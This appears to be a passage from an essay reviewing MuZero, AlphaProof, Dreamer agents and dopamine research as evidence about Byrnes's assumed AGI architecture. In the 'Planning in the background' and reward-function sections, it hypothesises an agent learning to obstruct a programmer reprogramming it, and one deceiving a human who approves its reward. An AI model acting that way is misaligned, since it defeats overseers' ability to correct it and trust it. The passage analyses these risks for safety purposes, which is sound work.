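More recent work changes the model itself. *TransZero* (2025) builds it from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so that the search can expand many parts of the tree at once. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses one world model to plan in multiple tasks, which is a step towards generality. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), divides the latent state into parts that represent separate objects. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*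 (2026) is theoretical, and studies MuZero's way of learning a latent state in control problems simple enough for proofs.

Byrnes said in 2021 that people were actively developing this kind of agent, and five years later they still are. This makes it more plausible that somebody will eventually scale one up, but researchers could also keep extending a method that never leads to AGI.

### AlphaProof and exact rules

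Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Google DeepMind modelled the agent on AlphaZero and, like AlphaZero, it searches without a learned world model. It looks for mathematical proofs in Lean, a computer language that checks whether a finished proof is correct. Lean also works out exactly what each step of a proof achieves, so the agent doesn't need to learn how its environment responds.

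AlphaProof's developers used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three problems, including the hardest. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, earning a silver-medal score. This took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

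Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver worked on both MuZero and AlphaProof. They knew well how to learn a model for search, but didn't use a learned model in AlphaProof, where exact rules were available. This suggests that developers see learning a world model as a disadvantage and do it only when they have to.

A system would need a learned model for most of what people do, since no program calculates exactly how a customer, a cell culture or a parliament will respond. AlphaProof is therefore not much evidence against a learned world model in AGI. But it shows that a system can do impressive work in a demanding field with only some of the five features, and developers may get quite far by turning other problems into ones that a computer can check.

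### MuZero and the assumed architecture

MuZero has four of the five features, each in a narrower form than Byrnes assumes.

| Feature | MuZero | Byrnes's assumed AGI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned separately for each game | Learned, and broad enough to include people and the agent itself |
| Critic | Learned, and reads the latent state | The same, but also evaluates ideas and half-finished projects |
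| Planner | Searches over the moves of a game | Considers thoughts as well as actions |
| Programmed reward function | The score or result of one game | A function for everything the agent does |
| Continual learning | Absent, since learning stops after training | Present throughout the agent's use |

The critic is the closest match, since it reads the latent state in both designs. But Byrnes keeps an agent's beliefs separate from its desires, whereas MuZero trains its world model and critic together, and nothing in that training leads the model to represent anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values or the results of search. A MuZero-style agent wouldn't learn that its programmer can open a laptop and modify it unless this had made a difference to those predictions. An AGI would probably need a model that learns about the world more broadly.

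MuZero's reward function is programmed, as Byrnes assumes, but its developers hardly had to design it, because board games have winners and Atari games display scores. Nobody has a comparable score for running a company or doing research, so MuZero's success is little evidence on whether programmers can write a reward function that makes a general agent capable, let alone safe. Developers who can't write one may turn to human feedback or to many separate rewards for tasks with checkable answers.

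MuZero's training is also separate from its use. During training, many copies of the agent play games while a central process updates the networks, and the copies periodically receive the new parameters. After a million updates, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the finished networks, which could still search but no longer learned. The algorithm would allow the updates to continue. But a game's rules never change, so experiments of this kind can't show whether MuZero's method would stay stable over years of learning in a changing world.

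## Experiments with Dreamer, which learns inside its world model

Dreamer agents also learn a world model, but they use it to generate imagined experience for training instead of to plan at decision time. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. Their earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), gives scores for individual tasks.

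### The world model

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. One is a running memory, h, which summarises what has happened so far. The other, z, is a set of codes that describe the current observation x, such as a frame of a video game. At each step, the world model computes:

h = sequence model(previous h, previous z, previous action)

z = encoder(h, x)

ẑ = dynamics predictor(h)

The commuter's h would record that she has just taken the tram from the bridge. Her z would describe what she sees when she looks out of the window, and ẑ would be her prediction of that view before she looks. The model draws both z and ẑ from probability distributions, so ẑ can sometimes be the square and sometimes the depot.

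From h and z together, the model predicts the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the observation itself, down to the pixels. Training reduces the sum of three errors:

L = L(prediction) + L(dynamics) + 0.1 × L(representation)

The first term measures the error in predicting the reward, the continuation and the observation. The other two measure the gap between the distributions for z and ẑ. The dynamics term moves the predicted distribution for ẑ towards the encoder's distribution for z, and the representation term moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. If the representation term had too much weight, the encoder could make its codes predictable by leaving out all information about the observations. DreamerV3 therefore gives this term a low weight, and both terms stop affecting training once the gap is small.

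### Learning from imagined sequences

To train its actor and critic, DreamerV3 encodes a situation from its stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. These steps have no real observations, so the model uses ẑ in place of z. In Minecraft, the agent reuses each real step about 32 times and can imagine 15 steps from it each time, or about 480 imagined steps for every real one, compared with at most 100 in Sutton's mazes.

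The critic learns to predict the return, with γ = 0.997. Fifteen steps show only the beginning of it, so the critic's own estimates have to supply the rest. The training target is a mixture called the λ-return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes in this form:

R = r + γ((1 − λ)v′ + λR′)

Here v′ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and R′ is the λ-return from that state. At the last imagined state, R is the critic's estimate. If the model predicts that the episode has ended, only r remains. With λ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary TD target. With λ = 1, it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only at the end. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95.

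Suppose instead that γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and the agent imagines two steps. The first brings no reward and leads to a state that the critic values at 5. The second brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state valued at 10. Working backwards:

second step: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 10

first step: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10) = 6.75

If the critic had valued the starting state at 4, training would raise that estimate and make the actor more likely to take the first action, even though the agent hasn't taken any real steps. The actor also gets a small bonus for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring. The critic also learns from stored real sequences, but these get less weight than imagined ones.

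When DreamerV3 plays a real game, it samples each action from the actor "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The world model only updates the latent state during play, so the standard agent lacks the decision-time planning that Byrnes assumes.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 in eight domains, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. They kept the settings the same throughout, apart from the size of the networks and how often the agent reused its experience. Researchers usually have to retune a reinforcement learning algorithm for each new kind of task, partly because rewards may be around 1 in one game and in the thousands in another. DreamerV3 compresses such numbers before predicting them:

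symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A value of 1 becomes 0.69 and a value of 1 million becomes 13.8, so one network can learn to predict either.

After training on 200 million frames per Atari game, DreamerV3 had a median score of 830% of the human tester's, compared with 693% for MuZero, according to the preprint. (Scoring conventions vary, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for MuZero.) In 30 tasks set in 3D environments, DreamerV3 averaged 71.4% of human performance, slightly ahead of a model-free agent called IMPALA that trained on ten times as much data. IMPALA reached 85.1% with a hundred times as much, but DreamerV3 was never trained on that amount. The comparison supports the claim that model-based agents learn faster, but it doesn't show whether they eventually perform better.

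In a set of small tests designed to isolate particular abilities, DreamerV3 scored only 0.01 out of 1 for exploration, while a model-free agent built to explore scored 0.68. DreamerV3's bonus for varied actions is evidently a poor substitute for the curiosity that Byrnes expects developers to program into AGI.

DreamerV3 used the same learning algorithm for every task but trained a new agent from scratch on each, so an agent that had mastered Pong would know nothing about Minecraft. This is broadly consistent with Byrnes's prediction, because he too imagines an algorithm that starts with random parameters and learns about whatever world it is in. DreamerV3's results make it more believable that one such algorithm could work in very different worlds, though all the worlds tested were far simpler than ours. Larger networks also did better and needed less real experience, across a range from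 12 million to 400 million parameters, so developers have at least one simple way to improve performance.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

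DreamerV3 was, to its developers' knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier lessons. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each agent used one GPU for about nine days. All ten found at least one diamond. None of the agents trained with three other algorithms found one, although some got as far as making an iron pickaxe.

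The result is less impressive when counted by episode instead of by agent. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in 0.4% of its 30-minute episodes. The setup also helped, since the agent could make an item with a single command, blocks broke faster than in the normal game, and the agent received an exact count of everything it was carrying.

The reward function helped too. It gave +1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and counted each only once per episode. It also gave or took 0.01 for each heart of health gained or lost. At 20 steps per second, with γ = 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. The agent reached the diamond by way of nearer rewards that people had laid out for it, and each imagined sequence lasted only three quarters of a second. It never had to simulate a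 long plan or value the diamond from the start, though its behavior looks like a long plan from the outside. Byrnes's argument, by contrast, requires an agent that cares about distant outcomes.

### Reconstruction compared with reward

Dreamer's world model learns from everything the agent observes, whereas MuZero's learns only from rewards, values and the results of search. Hafner and colleagues tested which signals matter for DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. They stopped errors in predicting reward and value from changing the latent state in one version, and errors in reconstructing the observation in another. DreamerV3 depended mainly on reconstruction, and the reward and value signals improved it further on only some of the tasks.

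This makes Dreamer's model a better match for the one Byrnes assumes. A Dreamer-type agent that often saw its programmer with her laptop would learn something about programmers and laptops even if they had never affected its reward, and it could use that knowledge once they did. Reconstruction also lets the model begin learning before the agent has found any reward.

In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 and MuZero scored 0. This is not good evidence that the world model helped, because PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, scored 2,368. Reconstruction also has a drawback, which is that the network has to describe details that make no difference to any decision. In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, small models did better when they ignored such details.

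Dreamer may not need to reconstruct pixels either. *MuDreamer* (2024) and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) present versions that learn without reconstructing the observation, an idea Yann LeCun has long favoured. The prediction about AGI depends less on reconstruction than on the model learning from experience unrelated to reward.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went further and trained an agent that did not interact with the real game until its final test. They did this because a partly trained robot can do damage, so it would be useful to train one entirely on recordings.

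The recordings were 2,541 hours of Minecraft that OpenAI had paid people to play, with their mouse movements and key presses. Dreamer 4 learned from them in three phases:

1. A large transformer learned to predict the video, given the player's actions. Together with a network that compresses the images, it has 2 billion parameters.
2. The developers added an actor and a reward predictor. The actor learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace, and the reward predictor learned to recognise when a task was complete, using events logged in the recordings.
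3. The developers froze the transformer, added a critic, and trained the actor and critic on imagined play that started from recorded situations. The critic again learned λ-returns. The actor lost some reward for departing from its earlier imitation of people.

Two details of this design help keep the model's predictions separate from the agent's aims. The actor can read the world model's internal state, but information about the current task can't flow back into the world model's predictions. Otherwise the model might predict success at a task merely because the agent was attempting it. Hafner and colleagues also trained the actor on extra clips of players succeeding but left those clips out of the world model's training "to avoid optimistic generations". One transformer serves both the world model and the actor, which in a sense fits John Wentworth's expectation that beliefs and desires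 share one structure. But the developers had to build a barrier inside it to get reliable predictions, which is modest evidence for the separation that Byrnes assumes.

They then tested each agent in 1,000 new worlds for 60 minutes each. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item. VPT is an agent that OpenAI trained to imitate 270,000 hours of online video. The next three agents imitated the paid players. One began with random parameters, one with Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, and one with Dreamer 4's own world model.

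| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
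| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

The last two columns show the effect of training in imagination by comparing the same agent before and after the third phase. This training made no difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, in 7 of the 1,000 episodes. In successful episodes, the agent also reached the iron pickaxe sooner, after 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. The actor must therefore have learned something in the model that it had not learned from imitation.

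The world model helped a great deal even before reinforcement learning began. Agents trained by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes when they started from the world model, compared with 0.6% when they started from scratch. Learning to predict what will happen next seems to teach an agent much of what it needs to act.

People also gave Dreamer 4 its plan, a fixed list of 25 instructions that it worked through during the test. The list began with 10 logs and 20 planks and ended with as many diamonds as possible. A version of the imitating agent with the same world model but no task instructions made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. The order of the steps, which a person would have to work out or look up, accounts for more of the result than training in imagination does.

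### How far to trust the imagined world

Hafner and colleagues tested the world model by asking a person to play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings with known actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video had action labels, its predictions were 85% to 100% as good as when all of them did, depending on the measure. On the same scale, it scored 76% to 80% in two regions of the game for which its training video had no action labels.

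If this holds for real footage, a future agent could learn much of its world model from ordinary internet video, which would remove one obstacle to a model as broad as the one Byrnes assumes. Hafner and colleagues have so far tried real footage only on a small scale, with recordings of robots and kitchens.

The model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, though. A player who turns away from a house for longer than that may find something else there when she turns back. The contents of her inventory sometimes change too.

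An actor can also learn to exploit such errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that errors compound along the sequences that the actor chooses, and that a fixed model fails most often in situations that only a changed actor would reach. He et al. found a similar problem in MuZero. DreamerV3 can correct such errors because it keeps collecting experience from the real game. Dreamer 4 can't, so it has to stay fairly close to what people did in the recordings, which limits how far it can improve on their play.

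### Later agents and reproductions

DreamerV3's code is public, and other groups have built on it. *DiffDreamer* (2026) adapts the approach to flying small drones, and *NashDreamer* (2026) extends it to competitive games where players have hidden information.

Other agents have outperformed DreamerV3. In Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft, the agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* earned 69.66% of the possible reward after 1 million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. In Minecraft, the Mirror agent from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes after about 10 million steps, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3 at that stage. Neither had found a diamond by then. Mirror used neither task rewards nor the simplified controls. It presumably started with knowledge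 from video, so this isn't a like-for-like test of the two algorithms, but it suggests that a programmed reward function may not be the only way to get this far.

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) lets the agent keep training its world model, actor and critic during each test. The tests were mazes in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to keep finding its way back to coloured targets. In the largest two-dimensional mazes, the extra training raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185, close to a human player's 201, and raised the score of a more recent relative of DreamerV3 from 172 to 244. In the smallest mazes, where DreamerV3 already did nearly as well as the human player, the extra training brought almost no gain.

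These numbers support Byrnes's view that some knowledge is better stored in an agent's parameters than in its short-term memory. But Burchi and colleagues reset the parameters at the start of every test, and they mixed new experience with old training data in equal parts because the agent might otherwise overfit to a small number of examples. An agent with one long life would have to keep old skills while learning new ones, without any resets.

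*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) addresses this second problem. Its agent learns four tasks and protects old skills by practising them inside its world model. After training, it retained a score of 0.815 on its first task, compared with 0.684 for an agent that instead imitated stored recordings of its own successes. Van Hasselt and colleagues had argued that replaying real experience could replace much of what a world model does, but here imagined experience did better. The comparison used three runs in simple environments.

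Dreamer 4 is harder to check independently because it is much larger. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) reports that a team backed by the company Reactor published an open reproduction in July 2026, with the full training process for the world model and a Minecraft demonstration. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch*, an unofficial version, covers simulated control tasks instead of Minecraft, and its developers say it is not a complete reproduction. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* goes through all three phases, but only on one small task, catching a ball in a cup. These projects show that outsiders can build parts of Dreamer 4, but repeating the diamond result would require training a full agent on the Minecraft recordings and testing it in the real game.

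### Planning in the background

An agent that acts from habit may seem safer than one that plans. When the programmer in Byrnes's example opens her laptop, a Dreamer agent takes whatever action its actor outputs, without first predicting what would happen if it tricked her.

However, the actor learns which actions to suggest by practicing in imagined sequences. If the agent keeps training while in use, it can start such a sequence from any memory of the programmer near her laptop. It could try out both letting her proceed and distracting her, and its critic could reinforce whichever seemed to lead to more reward. By the time she came to reprogram it, the agent might already have the habit of getting in her way. Its model would have to cover people well, and its critic would have to value outcomes far beyond the end of the imagined sequence. Neither is true of any existing Dreamer agent. But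 removing search at the moment of choice would not by itself remove the danger, because the agent could still learn foresight through imagined practice.

Developers can also add search to a Dreamer-type agent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) combines a Dreamer-type world model with model predictive control, in which the agent plans a short way ahead, acts, and then plans again. MuZero already trains its actor on the results of search, so the two families differ mainly in emphasis, and a future agent could easily combine their methods.

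### Longer goals and harder rewards

The Dreamer experiments leave out most of what makes Byrnes's agent worrying. In all of them, people chose the goal, and in Minecraft they also chose the steps towards it. Byrnes's agent has to find its own intermediate goals, such as making a smaller laser for a better microscope. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as future work, along with long-term memory and language understanding.

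The tasks were also short. At 20 actions per second, a year contains about 630 million actions, more than six times as many as DreamerV3 took in all its Minecraft training. For a reward a year away to keep half its value, γ would have to be within about a billionth of 1. A practical agent would presumably make its long-range decisions in steps longer than a twentieth of a second. Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this when it attaches credit directly to an idea. The standard Dreamer agents have no such mechanism, so their success isn't evidence of how hard it would be to add one.

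Reward functions are also unusually easy to write for Minecraft. The game keeps an exact record of what the player is carrying, and no move within the game can falsify it, so a more skilful agent earns more reward by finding more diamonds. If the reward depended on a person's approval, a more skilful agent could also get better at deceiving that person, and a reward function that worked well early in training might fail later. Dreamer 4's learned reward predictor is likely to be least reliable in situations unlike those in the recordings, which a much more capable agent would be the first to reach. The misalignment argument depends on whether a reward function stays adequate as an agent's abilities grow, and none of the experiments tests this.

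| | Assumed architecture | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned, and covers people, ideas and the agent itself | Learned for each game, from rewards, values and search results | Learned for each task or game, mainly by predicting observations |
| Critic | Learned, and evaluates thoughts and unfinished plans as well as situations | Learned, and evaluates the states that the search reaches | Learned, and evaluates imagined states during training |
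| Planner | Compares possible thoughts and actions before acting | Searches a tree of moves before each action | None when acting in the standard agent, which improves its actor in imagination beforehand |
| Source of reward | A function that the developers write for everything the agent does | The score or result of the game | The task's programmed rewards in DreamerV3, and a reward predictor trained on labelled recordings in Dreamer 4 |
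| Learning during use | Continues throughout the agent's life | Stops after training | DreamerV3 learns as it plays until training ends, and Dreamer 4 stays fixed once its offline training is over |

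## Evidence from the brain

MuZero and Dreamer have most of the five features, but neither is close to the general intelligence of people. If the human brain has all five, with innate drives supplying the reward, then at least one generally intelligent system with this design already exists, and researchers can try to find out how it works.

The argument depends on three claims: the brain does something like this, an AI could do it too, and developers will build such an AI. Brain research can directly support only the first. Continual learning needs little laboratory evidence, since people obviously keep learning throughout their lives. The other four features are harder to observe.

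### Dopamine and the critic

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in the striatum and elsewhere. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the firing of these neurons represents a TD error. Schultz had recorded the neurons in monkeys that saw or heard a cue shortly before getting juice. Early on, the neurons fired a burst when the juice came. After training, they fired at the cue and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

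A trained critic would produce the same pattern. Say the juice is worth 10 and the delay is short enough to ignore discounting. The cue comes as a surprise and raises the monkey's prospects from 0 to 10, so the TD errors are:

cue: 0 + 10 − 0 = 10

juice arrives: 10 + 0 − 10 = 0

no juice: 0 + 0 − 10 = −10

The match between dopamine recordings and temporal-difference (TD) learning is probably the best-known evidence that brains have something like a critic. Sutton developed TD learning partly from psychologists' theories of animal learning, so it was bound to fit some animal behavior, but he did not derive it from dopamine recordings.

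Neurons could fire in this pattern for some other reason, so it helps to look for the calculation itself. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, the experimenters stimulated cells in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and measured how dopamine neurons responded. If those cells carry the value estimate V, the response closely matched the part of the TD error that compares successive estimates:

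γV(now) − V(a moment ago)

During long, steady stimulation the two estimates are equal, so the formula gives a small negative number. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 if V is 10 and −2 if V is 20. The dopamine response did settle at a negative level, which was lower when stimulation was more frequent. Dopamine also strengthened these cells' responses to whatever the animal had just sensed, as expected if it updates V.

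The brain seems to have many discount factors, whereas a textbook critic has one. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later. They recorded 50 dopamine neurons, which differed in how steeply their response to the odour fell as the delay grew. One neuron had a discount factor of about 0.34 per second and another about 0.72. Neurons' discount factors in this task correlated with those in a second task, so the discount factor may be a fixed property of each cell. Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology quotes Masset as saying that people had previously taken the variation for noise.

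Several discount factors let an animal separate the size of a reward from its timing. A critic with γ = 0.72 values a reward of 1 after 1.5 seconds and a reward of 2.1 after 3.75 seconds at about 0.61 each. A critic with γ = 0.34 values them at 0.20 and 0.04. An animal with both estimates can tell that one reward is small and soon and the other large and late. Masset and colleagues confirmed in simulations that artificial learners with several discount factors could report when a reward was due, regardless of its size.

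These timescales are very short, though. At a discount factor of 0.72 per second, a reward one minute away keeps about three billionths of its value, yet people spend years studying for a degree. Either the brain also makes estimates that discount the future much more slowly, which a task lasting a few seconds can't detect, or, as Byrnes thinks, it handles distant goals in some other way. Dopamine recordings therefore provide the least evidence about long-range planning, the part that matters most to his argument.

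### Other accounts of dopamine

Some neuroscientists think the TD account is wrong even for short tasks. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to work out what tends to come before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

Looking forwards from a cue can give a different result from looking backwards from a reward. Suppose a tone sounds 90 times, food comes 10 times, and 9 of the 10 portions follow a tone. Food follows only 10% of the tones, so the tone is a poor predictor of food, but a tone precedes 90% of the portions, so it may well be part of the cause. Jeong and colleagues ran a series of tests in mice for which the two theories predict different dopamine signals, and reported that their own theory fitted better.

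Textbook TD also does not easily explain how timing affects learning. The experiments in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* used tones during which reward was less likely. Animals learned about equally fast with 20-second and 80-second tones when the tones were equally informative about reward, and they learned faster when an 80-second tone was more informative. It is not obvious why a TD learner that works in fixed time steps would behave this way. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) adds that earlier TD models assumed a ready-made set of timers in the brain for every stimulus, which would not scale to the number of stimuli in real life. The paper's alternative model learns its timing along with everything else.

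Both camps also have explanations for dopamine ramps, which are slow rises in dopamine. Masset and colleagues attribute them to neurons' different discount factors, while *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) connects them to the pace of events around the animal.

Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that seems to have nothing to do with value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, they studied mice that were learning which way to move when they heard different sounds. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine reflected how unexpected the mouse's own action was. One can write such an error as:

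error = 1 − P(action | situation)

If a mouse turns left when its tendency to do so was only 0.2, the error is 0.8. After many repetitions, the tendency might be 0.95 and the error only 0.05. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal often does in a situation, so habits can form without a critic. This learning can operate alongside reward-based learning in other parts of the striatum, and the assumed architecture doesn't rule out an extra system for habits.

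Researchers can't easily settle these disputes by measuring changes in dopamine alone. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) points out that dopamine seems able to affect both what an animal learns and how it moves in the next second or so, which often makes it unclear what a particular signal is for.

Byrnes's own rule for the critic already departs from the textbook account, so evidence against that account weakens his position less than it would a textbook defender's. But the data from monkeys, whose neurons fit the textbook rule very well, also support him less. If Jeong and colleagues are right, dopamine would be better evidence for a learned model of causes than for a critic. Animals would still need some way to judge which prospects are worth pursuing. It is therefore fairly safe to say that brains learn to evaluate situations, but much less safe to say that they do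 it by TD learning.

### Choosing with a model

Dopamine recordings also don't show whether people use a world model to choose. *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw et al., 2011) describes a game designed to test this. In outline, the player first chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to room 1 and B to room 2, but 30% of the time each leads to the other room. The player then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change gradually, so the player has to keep learning.

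Suppose she picks A, lands in room 2 by the unlikely route and wins. A model-free learner will be more inclined to pick A again, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based learner will notice that room 2 looks good and that B is the better way to get there. If she now puts her chance of winning at 0.4 in room 1 and 0.8 in room 2, her overall chances are:

A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

B: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

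Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-based and model-free learning in people's choices. Brain scans also showed both influences in the striatum, which many researchers had associated with model-free learning. The idea that the brain runs two systems side by side became common. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, for example, describes model-based systems as best explaining goal-directed behaviour and model-free systems as best explaining habits.

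Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) questioned this reading of the game in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They showed that a purely model-based player who has misunderstood the rules can make choices that look like a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior. When they explained the game more thoroughly, with a story that gave reasons for what happened, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. This strengthens the evidence that people use a world model but weakens the game as evidence for a separate model-free critic. People may still rely on such a critic when they are tired, rushed or repeating a very familiar task.

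A player could make model-based choices without looking ahead if she used her model after each round to correct her stored values, much as Dyna does. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, found some evidence that people do this. They adapted the game so that players saw an irrelevant feature at the moment when they would have made a model-based decision, and later asked them how much they liked it. How rewards changed the ratings depended on whether the player's action had been right in hindsight, so players seem to have used their models to update their stored values.

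There is also evidence that rats look ahead when making a choice. Some neurons in the hippocampus fire when a rat is in a particular place. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, these neurons represented positions ahead of it, first along one path and then along the other. This closely resembles Byrnes's idea that the brain considers plans one after another, although the rat may not have used these sequences to decide.

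So brains seem both to plan, as MuZero does, and to learn from their models in the background, as Dreamer does. But the tasks in these experiments, which involved two rooms and a fork in a maze, are no harder than the problems those systems already solve. The experiments don't explain how people plan a wedding or a research project.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A critic that learns only from past reward should be slow to adapt when an animal's needs change. Robinson and Berridge tested this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Each time one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the rat then got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite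 wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, even though they had found that much salt disgusting every time they had tasted it. The drugs didn't make them any keener on the other two levers. Once the rats' salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the solution again.

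Suppose the critic valued the lever at −10 after training. In TD learning, that value can change only when the lever is followed by something better or worse than expected. If salt were now worth +10, then with a step size of 0.5 the first pleasant taste would raise the value from −10 to 0, and the second would raise it to 5. The rats revalued the lever before any such taste. Adding the rat's bodily state to the critic's inputs wouldn't help either, because its training had never included a salt-starved rat.

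The rats must have known that the lever meant saltiness, and something in them must have evaluated saltiness afresh. Robinson and Berridge accept that this requires information from a model, but the model has to predict a sensation and not a stored value. Their explanation uses a formula that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

value now = r + log κ + γV(s′)

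Here r is what the rat has learned about the cue, and κ represents the rat's bodily state. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and nothing further follows, raising κ to 20 changes the value from −2 to about +1. But if the same κ applied to all three levers, the rats should have become keener on all of them, so κ must somehow apply only to salt.

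*Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that handles this more naturally. It learns a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's current needs. If it predicts 5 units of salt from the salt lever, a weight of −2 gives the lever a value of −10, and a weight of +2 gives it a value of +10. Only the salt weight has to change, and the sugar lever's value stays the same.

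Other experiments support the salt result. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food triggered less dopamine release when rats were full, without any new pairing of the cue with the food. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports the response to salt itself. Tasting salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons in normal conditions but produced large peaks when the rats were short of sodium.

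These findings are evidence against the simplest critic but fit the rest of the architecture quite well. The rat's world model predicts a salty taste, and its innate drives evaluate that prediction. This resembles Demski's idea of an agent that applies its reward function directly to imagined outcomes. An AI could work the same way if its developers ran its programmed reward function on predicted observations.

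### Rats that did not know they wanted a drink

Rats don't always adapt so readily to a new need. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes contrasts the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they later tested the rats thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected, only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

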